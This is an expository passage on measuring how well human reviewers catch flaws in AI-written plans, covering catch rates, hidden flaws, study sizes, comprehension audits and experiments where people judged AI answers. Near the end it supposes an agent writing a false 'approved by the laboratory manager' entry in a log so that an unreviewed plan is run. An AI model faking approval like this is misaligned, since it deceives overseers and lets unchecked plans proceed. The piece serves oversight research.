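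Reviewers can miss an error because they overlook the evidence or because they can't judge it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection and points out that the relevant cues must be available and that people must notice them. After recording a reviewer's verdict, researchers could show the reviewer the flawed step and ask again. A reviewer who then sees the problem may only need a checklist or more time, while one who still sees nothing wrong needs more knowledge.

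The sound plans matter because reviewers can make them worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use AI agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. When people could change the agents' plans, they repaired some flawed ones but made some good ones worse. If reviewers can edit plans, a study should count the sound plans they make worse as well as their false alarms.

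Such a series would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 independent verdicts on flawed plans for each generation. If only 5% of plans were flawed, they would need nearly 8,000 plans per generation. Studies will therefore probably use a higher share of flawed plans than reviewers see at work. That may make reviewers more suspicious, so researchers should also run a smaller test with a realistic share.

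Finally, the catch rate does not reflect how much harm each error would do. Suppose 45 of the 50 flawed plans would each do one unit of harm and the other five would each do 100 units. Two reviewers each catch 30 of the flawed plans, a catch rate of 60%. The first catches 30 minor flaws and none of the severe ones, leaving 15 + 500 = 515 units of harm. The second catches 25 minor flaws and all five severe ones, leaving 20 units.

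*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors at the moments when a mistake would be permanent, and its method would also suit people. An agent works in a simulated office, and before each action it can't undo, the supervisor either lets it proceed or replaces the action with another. The supervisor can intervene only once in a run. Letting the agent make a mistake counts against the supervisor, and so does intervening when the agent would have succeeded.

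### Flaws missing from the answer key

Even a careful study can count only the flaws that someone has identified. In the first example, suppose that 25 of the 950 supposedly sound plans have flaws that no evaluator can see, and that the reviewer approves all 25. The measured catch rate is still 30 out of 50, or 60%, but the true rate is 30 out of 75, or 40%. Of the 875 approved plans, 45 (5.1%) are flawed, not the 20 counted in the study.

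Hidden flaws can also make a falling catch rate look like a rising one. If the next planner's plans had 40 visible flaws and 60 hidden ones, and the reviewer caught 26 of the visible ones, the measured catch rate would rise to 65% while the true rate fell to 26%.

Asking evaluators what they might be missing won't reveal differences they can't perceive. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a short proof. If two things look identical to an evaluator who sees them separately, the evaluator will give the same report on both. The evaluator can learn of this blind spot only from someone or something that can tell the two apart.

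The results of carrying out a plan can reveal such a difference. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies record defects in AI-generated work, including how severe each defect was, who reviewed the work and when the defect was found. These records would include errors that every reviewer missed. But defects in older plans have had more time to surface, so a comparison between generations should count only those found within, say, six months of approval. Nobody carries out rejected plans, so outcomes don't show how many of them were sound. Testing them in a simulation could help.

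Outcomes can also mislead. A flawed plan may succeed by luck, and an agent may carry out a sound plan badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and must also supervise the agents while they work. And some outcomes come too late to be useful. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after its release has done serious harm.

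Formal checks can find some flaws before anyone runs the plan. In the laboratory system, software checks a custom method against the instrument's requirements before the scientist sees the approval panel. Such a check doesn't depend on whether the plan looks human or strange. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof that no person would have thought of. But it can check only requirements that someone has written down. It can confirm that an experiment stays within budget without showing that the experiment answers the scientist's question.

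Bowkis and colleagues also suggest tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Experts provide the correct answers, and researchers test whether less knowledgeable reviewers catch the errors, with or without help. Research projects finished after the planner's training data ended could serve the same purpose, because people know the results but the planner wasn't trained on them. These methods would reveal flaws that ordinary reviewers miss, but experts miss flaws too, and a method that helps less knowledgeable reviewers find errors experts can see may not help experts find errors that only the planner could detect.

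### Judges who knew the AI was sometimes wrong

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used questions with expert-checked answers to test whether simple forms of help make people better judges of an AI's answers. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The judges mostly lacked the knowledge to answer them. They knew that the answers came from an AI that was usually but not always right.

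In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions and could discuss them with GPT-3.5. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right. The participants were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model's direct answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

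In the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, participants reached the right answer 72 times, a catch rate of about 38%. The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. This may overstate how well they detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model's own replies during the discussion supported the right answer. Participants found contradictions in the model's replies, or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, in only 40 of the 72.

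In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the others. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Ten other people who worked without AI also averaged 73%, with scores from 50% to 90%.

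The judges in these studies did not have to judge authorship, and they still missed many errors. The studies used old models and two-answer questions rather than plans, and experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research suggestions were likely to help. Better assistance might work. But Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that its participants had probably benefited from knowledge the model lacked. That advantage will shrink as models gain more knowledge.

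### Auditing what reviewers understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether people understand the AI-written work they approve. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work at an AI company, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would question the people responsible at short notice, and those people couldn't use AI to produce their answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to show adequate understanding. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does when researchers in the field don't know.

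If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. The auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If people lacked the necessary understanding of a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share were 5%, they would need 90 audits for the same chance.

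The proposal responds to signs that people are reviewing AI code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects and counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate for changes with signs of AI use had fallen to 36% of the rate for all changes in early 2024. The rate for changes without such signs had fallen to 46% of the same baseline, perhaps because reviewers had much more code to read or because some AI use left no trace. The study didn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

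Nobody has tried the audits yet, and reviewers can understand a plan without finding its flaws. A doctor, for example, could explain every line of a treatment plan and not notice a missing drug. Researchers could test how useful the audits are by planting errors in plans and checking whether teams that pass the audits catch more of them than teams that fail. The audits might also block good work by a planner that is much better than its reviewers, because no one could explain its best plans well enough to pass. A company would then have to choose between giving up those plans and approving them without understanding them.

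### Where authorship still matters

Authorship still matters when a company needs to know who is responsible for a plan. Under the audit proposal, whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable, however much of it an AI did. That requires a record of who gave the instructions and who approved the results. To track defects in AI work, companies also need to know which parts an AI wrote. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that they may have to build systems to record this.

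The approval itself could also be false. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists unclear provenance as one way people's dealings with AI agents fail, including cases where users can't tell whether a person has checked something. If an agent writes "approved by the laboratory manager" in a log, a colleague may run a plan that no person has reviewed. Careful reading is a weak defence because the words would be the same whether a person or an AI wrote them. A digital signature that only the manager can produce is much better evidence.

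Readers can also mistake AI text for independent human evidence. Suppose a reader gives a plan a 50% chance of being safe, then sees three reports concluding that it is safe. Each report is four times as likely to reach that conclusion if the plan is safe than if it isn't. If three people reached their conclusions independently, the reader should raise the probability to about 98%. If one model wrote all three reports and would make the same mistake in each, they count as only one report, and the probability is 80%. Bowkis and colleagues describe this danger for safety research, where ten papers by the same AI agent could all depend on one wrong assumption. People can share mistakes too, but a reader who thinks three people wrote the reports has no reason to suspect that they all came from the same model.
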